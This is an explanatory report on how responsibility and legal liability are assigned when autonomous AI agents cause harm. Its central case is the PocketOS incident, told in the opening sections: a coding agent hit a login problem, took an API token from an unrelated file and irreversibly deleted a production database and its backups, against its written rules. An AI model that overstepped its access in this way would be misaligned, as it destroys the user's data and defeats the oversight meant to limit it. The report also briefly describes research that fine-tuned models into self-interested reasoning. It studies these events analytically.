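# Accountability for failures of autonomous AI agents: how human responsibility is assigned and deflected

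## The people behind an AI agent and what it means to answer for it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. Nobody can sue an agent, fine it or dismiss it. When one does damage, any explanation or payment must come from the people and companies around it, who often disagree about which of them owes it. One such disagreement followed after PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost a database in April 2026.

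### The PocketOS incident

On Friday, April 24, a coding agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the company's system for testing changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a kind of login problem, and searched for another way in. It found an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, which deleted the storage volume holding the live database. By Crane's account, Railway's backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds.

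On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who came to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, according to an April 27 message from Crane reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

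Four companies were involved in this incident. PocketOS was the deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems. The user, the person who gives the agent a particular task, was apparently Crane himself. The word developer covers both the company that trains the model and the company that builds the agent product, which were different firms in this case. Railway ran the infrastructure on which the agent acted and was neither deployer nor developer.

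| Party | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS and Jer Crane | Deployer and user | The task, the project's written rules, the files within the agent's reach, the choice of host and backups |
| Anysphere | Developer of Cursor, the coding tool | The tool's built-in instructions, its approval settings, its blocks on destructive commands |
| Anthropic | Developer of Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside Cursor | The model's training |
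| Railway | Cloud host | What a token could do, how fast a deletion took effect, where backups sat |

Reporters confused these firms with one another. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, described Cursor as Railway's product, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described Anthropic as its operator.

Crane blamed his suppliers. He wrote that Anysphere had advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems, and that these had failed. He thought Railway's failures were worse because they were architectural and exposed every customer: the API deleted a volume without asking for confirmation, and every token carried full permissions. He left the model's part for a later article. He said little about PocketOS itself, except that it had paid for the most expensive model, had written explicit safety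 rules, and would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Some readers objected that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes his reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it".

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, conceded more in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the delay to the API. But Abdelwahab contradicted Crane about tokens, writing that narrower ones existed, some limited to one project or environment, though he admitted that the setup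 process did not make the choice obvious. The two men were partly discussing different kinds of limits. Crane had wanted a token that could only manage web domains, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab listed limit where a token works more than what it can do there.

Anysphere and Anthropic stayed out of it, at least in public: Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when Railway's account appeared.

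Outsiders also disagreed about who was to blame. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) quotes the most viral response to Crane's post, which called the disaster "100% this guy's fault". In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (2026), Jason Priebe, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, traced the loss to a token with too much power, a missing confirmation step, backups kept beside the live data and the lack of human approval for irreversible commands. He blamed Railway for most of these failures and whoever had set up Cursor for the last. Public registers emphasize the AI's role more. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists PocketOS as both the alleged deployer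 and one of the victims, but lists Railway only among the systems involved.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Some of these people were answering different questions, because the word "responsible" has at least four meanings. A person or a thing can be responsible in one sense but not the others.

The simplest sense of responsibility is causal. Something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The agent's command, the token in the stray file, and the API that acted on the command immediately were all causes of the loss. Causing a loss is not enough to deserve criticism, since a storm can cause one too.

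Moral blame is a judgment that someone deserves criticism. It usually requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might result. Crane's defense is mostly that he did not know. That defense is fairly strong for the token, since by his account nothing in Railway's setup process warned him what it could do, and Abdelwahab partly agrees. It is weaker for the backups, because Crane himself quotes the line in Railway's documentation which states that wiping a volume deletes them, though he complains that it was hard to find. Blame also tends to depend on outcomes. Getting the data back did not change how Railway had acted before the deletion, but Crane, who wrote on Saturday that Railway's response appalled him, was telling ABC News by Tuesday that Cooper had stepped in fast.

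Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to obey a court order issued because of it. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. A contract can also relieve a careless company of most of what it would otherwise owe.

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. In Bovens's own version, the actor may then face consequences. Courts, regulators, boards of directors and customers can all be forums.

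Concern with liability tends to draw attention away from accountability. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook other useful parts of responsibility, including answerability. A company can settle a claim without explaining anything, or publish a frank account of its failure without paying anything. Railway's blog post and Crane's interview with the software company ServiceNow were each an account in Bovens's sense, or part of one. In ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, Crane shows on camera the rules file, the place where the token was stored and the session log. The forum was weak, however, because it consisted largely of strangers on X, who could question and judge but had no power to make Anysphere or Anthropic reply.

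Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be a real actor because it lacks legal personhood. When Crane prompted the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and many headlines called this a confession. Whatever the list is worth as evidence, the agent risked no penalty by producing it. Nguyen and colleagues propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", so that auditors can use the reasons it generates to trace its behavior back to design choices and training data. They present this as a method of study and do not suggest that the system is culpable.

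### Four barriers to accountability

When ordinary software causes harm, someone wrote or typed the instruction that did it. An agent receives a goal and generates the steps itself. Abdelwahab, describing the difference from a cloud company's perspective, says that a human running a command knows the reason for it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of a task that can drift. As far as anyone has shown, no person at any of the four companies chose to delete the database. The deletion had many causes, and it was over before anyone could have intervened.

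Much of the difficulty predates AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were losing accountability as they came to rely on computers, and named four barriers to accountability, all of which were present at PocketOS.

The problem of many hands arises when a large group builds and runs a system. Each member contributes a part, so it is hard to find anyone who meets the usual conditions for blame. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* credits the phrase to the political scientist Dennis Thompson and warns of the opposite mistake, in which a search for a single culprit hides faults in the system and makes a scapegoat of one person. AI models involve contributors that ordinary software does not have. Nguyen and colleagues further trained three fairly small models on a dataset of social norms that its makers had drawn from Reddit communities. In one version the examples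 followed norms of fairness, and in the other they broke them. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas about keeping or revealing secrets. After the norm-breaking training, the models tended to justify their choices by self-interest, where they had earlier appealed to safety. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer or toolmaker can write, could override this effect, and a bad one could also undo the safe behavior of a model without the extra training. Forum users, the people who compiled the dataset, whoever did the extra training and whoever wrote the prompt may therefore each have contributed to a single choice by such a model.

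Bugs are another barrier to accountability. Programmers regard some errors as inevitable, and once people see bugs as a natural hazard, a harmful one seems like nobody's fault. People now take the same attitude toward AI models. Abdelwahab remarks of the deletion that a machine built to predict the next word will behave like one. That may be true, but a host that expects such behavior has reason to take precautions, and it can add a delay to deletions as easily before an accident as after one.

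People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum observed that a machine is convenient to blame when it stands between a person's decision and its effect. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" is a clear example, though he also named the gap in Railway's endpoint in the same statement. The OECD entry puts more emphasis on the machine, since its short explanation of the harm begins with the agent's decision.

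The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim full property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* follow this pattern closely. The company keeps all rights in Cursor and assigns to the customer whatever rights it has in the code that Cursor generates. A customer who turns on the feature that runs generated code without review assumes all the risks, including data loss, and is "solely responsible" for the results. Anysphere offers the service "as is" and caps its own liability at six months of the customer's fees or $100, whichever is greater. These clauses may not have applied to PocketOS, because business customers can have separate agreements, the cap holds only as far as the law allows, and Crane has not said whether the agent was running in the automatic mode. Still, they show how a company can arrange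 in advance to bear very little of a loss like his.

### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

Nissenbaum thought that responsible people exist and that the four barriers hide them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases no one is responsible. He started from the usual view that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over its behavior and can foresee it at least roughly. A machine that learns acts on its experience as well as on rules that a programmer wrote, so its manufacturer cannot fully predict its behavior and its operator cannot fully control it. The machine cannot be blamed either. Matthias concluded that for some harms no one meets both conditions, and that blaming a person for them would be unjust. He called this the responsibility gap.

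Matthias was thinking partly of machines that keep learning while in use, which a coding agent doesn't have to do. His argument still applies to agents, because they are already hard to predict when they ship. Nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to delete a volume when a login fails, and reading the model could not have revealed one.

The main reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for an agent without controlling or foreseeing its steps, because they choose its task, its access and how closely to supervise it. Those choices largely settle how much damage it can do. Markus Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that an agent generates its own intermediate steps but gets the power to carry them out from people. At PocketOS, the agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access its token gave it. Brinsa also gives a hypothetical case in which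 a user asks for a draft reply to a complaint, the deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set the product to send without confirmation. If private information leaks, the user's request explains very little of the leak, but the user, deployer and developer each made a choice that someone can examine.

Foresight likewise doesn't require predicting the exact command, only the general kind of accident, and this kind was predictable. Priebe says that the missing precautions come from security practice decades older than AI agents, and that a human contractor with the same access might have done the same thing. Crane's own post supports Priebe's argument. To show a pattern in Cursor's failures, Crane lists earlier cases in which the tool deleted people's files, including one from December 2025 in which the user had told it not to run anything.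 If those cases were public before April, Anysphere had reason to expect another, and a careful customer could have known of the danger too.

The reply is convincing for most of what happened at PocketOS, but less so where people hardly made a choice. Crane left a token in a file without knowing that it could delete his database. Railway knew what such a token could do but not that an agent was working near this one, while PocketOS knew about the agent but not the token's powers. Each party had only half of the knowledge that the usual test for blame requires. Each should probably have looked for the other half, but failing to do so is less serious than knowingly taking the risk.

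A person supervising an agent can step in only if there is time, and nine seconds is not much. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents and so has an interest in the point, writes that the agent worked far faster than Crane could review. For fast agents, then, supervision mostly means setting limits beforehand. A deployer might set sensible limits, follow every instruction from its suppliers and still have a kind of accident nobody had seen before. In that case, nobody seems to be to blame. The company can still be accountable, because it can owe its customers an explanation of something it could not have foreseen, and a legislature can decide that it must pay as well.

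The model developer's responsibility is the hardest to assign. Anthropic did not choose the agent's task, access or supervision at PocketOS, and it presumably could not have known what was in the company's files. But its training shaped the model's tendency to carry on with a credential it happened to find instead of stopping to ask. The usual reply does not cover such a choice, which was made long before the accident and applied to every customer.

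## How courts decide who pays for the harm

To recover money in court, a victim has to pick a defendant and prove every element of a recognized legal claim against it. Suppose one of the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had sued over its missing bookings. It had a contract with PocketOS but presumably none with Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic, so it could sue only PocketOS for breach of contract. Its other main options would be negligence, an employer's liability for its employees, and product liability. An agent's unpredictability makes some of these claims much harder to prove but barely affects others.

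### Negligence

Victims of harm that nobody intended usually sue for negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and that the breach caused damage. Many legal scholars think AI strains this test because its makers and users cannot foresee exactly what it will do. Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, disagrees. *Liability for AI Agents* attributes much of the worry to a habit of assuming that new technology needs new law, and argues that American tort law needs only targeted changes.

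According to Herbosch, developers have fairly settled duties to build reliable software and to give clear enough instructions for using it. A deployer's duty usually comes from its relationship with the victim, as a doctor's does with a patient. Using AI does not by itself create a duty, but anyone who creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. Deleting a database rarely injures anyone physically, so the rental firm would have to base its claim on a relationship. PocketOS was the firm's supplier and held its records, so it plausibly owed the firm a duty. It is more doubtful that Railway or Anthropic owed a duty to a customer's customer.

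For breach, American courts can use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a cloud host could delay all deletions for $20,000 a year. If there is a 30% chance each year that an agent will destroy customer data worth $100,000, and the delay would prevent it, the expected loss is $30,000 and the host is careless not to adopt the delay. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $10,000 and the host can reasonably save its money. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real probability for AI agents, so a plaintiff would have to argue from earlier accidents, such as the deletions Crane listed in his post. The uncertainty matters less when the precaution is cheap, as a confirmation step usually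 is.

An AI agent's unpredictability weakens the case for foreseeability less than many scholars assume. Herbosch points out that the law, like ordinary moral judgment, requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the category of harm, and data destruction is an obvious category for a coding agent that can reach live systems. Herbosch limits the argument to systems built for specific tasks and accepts that more autonomous ones might cause kinds of harm nobody could have predicted. A coding agent that can run almost any command is already less confined than a tool that reads medical scans, so the argument is weaker for unusual harms, though it still holds for data deletion.

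Reasonable care is harder to define for a developer. Every model makes mistakes, and Herbosch notes that no single measure of accuracy shows when a system is good enough, because some errors do far more harm than others. A coding agent that stops to ask an unnecessary question wastes a minute, while one that wrongly deletes a storage volume can destroy a company's records. A careful developer would therefore accept many needless stops to avoid one such deletion. But an agent that stops too often is useless, and people who see constant warnings tend to stop reading them.

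A deployer's conduct is easier to examine. Herbosch would ask whether the deployer chose an agent suited to the job and supervised it diligently. Where supervision is not feasible, the focus shifts to the decision to use the agent and to keep using it. This applies to the PocketOS deletion, which nobody could have interrupted. A court would look at what Crane knew when he gave the agent its task, which files he left accessible to it and whether he kept backups elsewhere.

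Unpredictability affects causation more than any other element. The victim must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. This can be difficult because even a well-built agent sometimes fails, but how difficult depends on which precaution was missing. If Railway's API had delayed deletions as its dashboard did, the volume would almost certainly have been saved. A claim that Anthropic should have trained the model differently is much harder to prove. If better training would have prevented 40% of such deletions, any particular deletion would probably have happened anyway, so the victim would lose even though poor training had raised the risk considerably.

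Courts have dealt with this problem in medicine, where doctors can rarely say whether proper treatment would have saved a given patient. The loss-of-chance doctrine lets a court award compensation for the lost probability of a better result. In the training example, it could award $40,000 for a loss of $100,000. Herbosch would extend such doctrines to AI, but courts have mostly confined them to medical malpractice, so a company that lost its data could not count on them. Herbosch also suggests treating log-keeping as part of a developer's or deployer's duty. A defendant without records would struggle to show that it had been careful.

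A developer may argue that the deployer's carelessness was the real cause of the harm. Tesla made this kind of argument after a crash involving a semi-autonomous car. Herbosch doubts that it will often succeed, because under American law it can be negligent to make someone else's negligence possible. For example, a developer who expects customers to leave passwords unsecured has to plan for that.

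The claim could fail on damage, even though that looks like the easiest element to prove. Negligence law sometimes denies compensation for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. A rental firm that lost a Saturday's business would have suffered mostly this kind of loss, and American courts have disagreed about whether data is property.

### Employees, agents and *Mobley v. Workday*

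Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay when an employee carelessly causes harm in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. AI agents resemble employees in that companies give them work much as they would a junior engineer. If the rule applied to agents, it would hardly matter that an agent's mistake was unpredictable, because an employer is liable for surprising mistakes as well as ordinary ones.

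Employer liability fits AI agents badly because it depends on a wrong by the employee, and software, which is not a legal person, cannot owe or breach a duty. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court would therefore have to ask whether those people were careless, as it would in a negligence claim. Some scholars would extend employer liability to software by analogy. Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023), for example, proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI. Courts adopting it would still have to choose a standard of care for software, perhaps by comparing it with a competent human engineer or with other agents on the market.

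In law, the word "agent" has an older meaning, which is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. The supplier of an AI system can be an agent in this sense, even though the system cannot. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in federal court in California, rests on this theory. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces its history. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over forty, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of the companies rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

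Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group and require no proof of intent. She reasoned that, on the facts he alleged, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and did more than simply apply employers' criteria. She also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person.

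The theory is weakest on control. In law, an agent works under its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results and overrule a rejection. The power to overrule has little practical effect if an employer never looks at rejected applications, but under the Restatement an unused right still counts. Chang also thinks the theory can survive the federal government's 2025 withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because the theory rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent" in the statutes.

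No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants for the age claims, and in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age group. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could cover millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself a software vendor and says employers made all the hiring decisions at issue. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants describe the same rejections or silence from employers that never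 switched those features on. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The case would not directly help a company that lost its data, because the claim depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes. But it suggests that a supplier cannot always avoid liability by saying it only makes a tool, once customers have handed it part of a decision. Judge Lin's theory makes the supplier liable for its own part, whereas vicarious liability would make the customer liable for what the supplier did.

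### Product liability in the United States and Europe

In product liability cases, courts focus on the product rather than the defendant's conduct. The victim must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the damage. An agent's bad decision does not by itself prove a defect, because even a sound agent will sometimes decide badly. Lawyers describe product liability as liability without fault, but this is only partly true of American law.

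A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a faulty sensor in one car. The maker is liable for the defect no matter how careful it was. Most failures of AI agents look more like design defects, since every copy of the model has the same tendencies. In design defect cases, many courts ask whether the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and whether leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". As Herbosch observes, this is close to a negligence test. Other courts ask what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, which is hard to determine when everyone knows it can fail. A third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning, and a developer can often protect itself by giving an adequate warning.

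In the PocketOS case, the alternative-design test would favor a complaint about Cursor's controls over one about the model. A plaintiff could describe a dependable block on destructive commands, estimate its cost and demonstrate that it works. The plaintiff would need expert testing, and probably access to Anthropic's records, to show that a differently trained model would have been safer and no less useful. As a remedy, Herbosch proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer liable regardless of care. That would help when someone can identify the bad data. But a model can also learn to continue past an obstacle from examples that contain no error, and Herbosch acknowledges that bad data is only one source of bad output.

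American plaintiffs would face two further obstacles. Courts have sometimes classified software as a service rather than a product, and an agent that runs on its developer's servers by subscription resembles one, though Herbosch expects courts to accept AI agents as products. The more serious obstacle is that product liability consistently excludes purely economic loss, so the claims of most companies that lose business data would fail, however defective the agent was.

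The European Union has moved further toward liability without fault. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states have until December 9 of that year to write them into national law. The rules cover stand-alone software, AI systems and software offered as an online service, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024). Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it noncommercially.

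A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. According to Hogan Lovells in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, it provides for access to evidence and for presumptions, which the defendant can rebut, that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A court can apply such a presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under one of the directive's explanatory clauses, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

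These rules would still not help PocketOS or the rental firms. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the data is not used for professional purposes, according to the summary in Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*. A family could have a claim if a household agent erased its photographs, but a company that lost its booking system to the same fault would not.

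Some uncertainty remains about which agents the new rules cover. A product already on the market stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring it under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers replace the models inside their agents every few months, so the new rules could soon cover many existing agents. National laws also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) identified differences over disclosure and over the development risk defense. That defense protects a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers will probably invoke it for strange model behavior, but it should be weak if users have already publicized that type of failure.

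In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for victims whom product liability leaves out. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as consumers. If a victim showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A European business that loses data to someone else's agent must therefore rely on its contract or on national negligence law, and proving causation remains difficult.

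### Contract

A business customer usually has the best chance of recovering its loss by suing for breach of contract. It must show that the defendant made a promise, broke it and thereby caused the loss, but it often need not show that the defendant was careless. If PocketOS had promised that bookings would be available on Saturday morning, it broke that promise when they were not, whether the cause was an agent, a flood or an employee's mistake. The agent's unpredictability helps the defendant only if the contract promised no more than reasonable care, because the court must then decide what care was reasonable.

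Contract law also compensates for economic loss, including lost profits that both sides could have foreseen when they made the agreement. A car rental firm's dependence on its bookings is easy to foresee. When an agent makes the promise, the deployer may be liable for it, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's wrong advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. The rental firm could sue PocketOS, and PocketOS could then try to recover from Railway and Anysphere under its own agreements with them. Because each agreement has its own promises and limits, a company in the middle may owe its customers far more than it can recover from its suppliers.

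### Dividing a loss between several parties

When several parties are at fault, a judge or jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. Apportionment rules, which differ among American states, then convert those percentages into money. Suppose an agent destroys data worth $100,000. The victim is 10% at fault for keeping no backup, the user 50% for giving a reckless instruction, and the deployer 40% for giving the agent too much access. The user has no money or insurance.

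| Rule | What the victim recovers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | The deployer owes only its own 40%, and the user's 50% is uncollectible |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | The deployer owes everything except the victim's own 10% |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | Any fault by the victim defeats the claim |

The first two results assume comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation in proportion to its fault. If the user could pay, the victim would receive $90,000 under both, so the choice between them determines who bears the share of a party that cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the deployer can seek $50,000 from the user but will get nothing. It therefore pays more than twice its own share, which seems harsh. The alternative is for the victim to bear that $50,000 loss, though it was the least at fault and did not choose the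 user or the agent.

Only a few places, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply contributory negligence. In a negligence suit against Railway there, PocketOS could recover nothing if the jury found it even slightly careless for leaving the token in a file.

Many states compromise by setting a fault threshold, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. Under one version, a victim recovers nothing once its own fault reaches 50%. Another applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Under the second rule, the deployer in the example, at 40%, would owe $40,000. At 50% it would owe $50,000, but at 51% the victim could demand the full $90,000 from it. That $40,000 difference depends on a single percentage point, and no jury can measure fault that finely.

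The example leaves out the developer. Nguyen, Xu and their colleagues regard the split of liability between a deployer and its model's developer as mainly a matter for contract, because both are usually companies able to negotiate. Colorado instead has courts decide the split in some discrimination cases. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. When someone sues under state discrimination law over such a decision, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

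Under the act, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to, and the system materially influenced the decision. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their products' uses narrowly, but a developer that disclaims a use in the manual while advertising it to customers still risks liability. The act creates no new joint and several liability and no new right to sue. Like California's AB 316, it also bars defendants from using the technology as an excuse.

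The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made on or after that date. The state's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes the start date as conditional on finishing those rules, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. The act does not cover a deleted database. It matters for AI agents as a model, because another legislature could apply the same division of fault to other kinds of harm.

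### Caps, indemnities and insurance

Companies use three kinds of contract terms to agree in advance on who will bear much of the cost. One is a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other. Under Anysphere's standard cap of six months' fees, a deployer that pays $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. If it had to pay the $90,000 in the example and the agent's developer was partly to blame, it would still bear at least $88,800. A victim who never agreed to the cap can still sue the developer, but must overcome the problems of duty, causation and economic loss. Some courts refuse to enforce a cap after gross negligence, and the EU directive bars manufacturers from limiting by contract their liability to injured people.

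If a deployer has promised to indemnify its supplier, meaning to cover the supplier's legal bill, a victim can win against the supplier and the deployer will pay. The party with less bargaining power may therefore bear a loss that a court attributed to the other. Colorado's act voids such promises between developers and deployers when they would cover a party's own part in unlawful discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or marketed. A company that cannot pass on its liability has more reason to look for faults beforehand. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability provisions may push companies toward the risk assessments that the legislature had just stopped requiring.

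Insurance can spread the remaining cost, and Colorado's act leaves companies free to buy it. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Such exclusions matter most to small deployers, which have few assets. If the deployer in the example had no insurance and no savings, the victim could win a judgment for $90,000 under joint and several liability and still collect nothing.

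## The defense that the AI acted on its own

Negligence, product liability and contract claims all depend on what a person or company did, sold or promised. A defendant can try to avoid those questions with the autonomy defense, the argument that the AI caused the harm on its own and the defendant should not be held responsible. An airline tried an early version and lost, and California later banned the defense. Two lawsuits against OpenAI over a break-in by its agents are now testing how effective the ban is.

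### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required passengers to request it before flying. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won in February 2024.

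Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to a page with the correct policy. It also denied liability for information from its representatives, including a chatbot, but never explained why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, but a BBC report attributes it to Air Canada, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the later ban, quotes that report.

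Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

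The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was an easy one because the chatbot took no action beyond giving a customer wrong information in the airline's name, as an outdated web page might have done. Rivers's reasoning extends naturally to an agent that makes promises to customers, but it offers little guidance on an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, where nobody is relying on a company's statement.

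### What AB 316 bars and what it leaves open

The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defense, and its only example of one who had tried was Air Canada. The California legislature banned the defense anyway in AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Maggy Krell. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) has three short parts.

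Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers coding agents, chatbots and the software that ranks posts on social media. It probably excludes a simple script that deletes old files every night, because the script infers nothing.

Subdivision (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If a car rental firm sued over the PocketOS deletion in California, the ban would cover PocketOS, Anysphere and Anthropic. It probably would not cover Railway, which neither built nor used the agent, so Railway could still use its chief executive's phrase "rogue customer AI" in its defense.

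Under subdivision (c), a defendant may still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence that someone else was at fault. The wording is loose, because an affirmative defense is normally something a defendant must prove to defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed, whereas the plaintiff usually has to prove causation and foreseeability. It probably means only that defendants can still dispute them.

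TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill, which had no subdivision (c). They accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence of how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still rebut them. The legislature nevertheless wrote those three issues into the bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the amendments ended the opposition and the bill passed unanimously.

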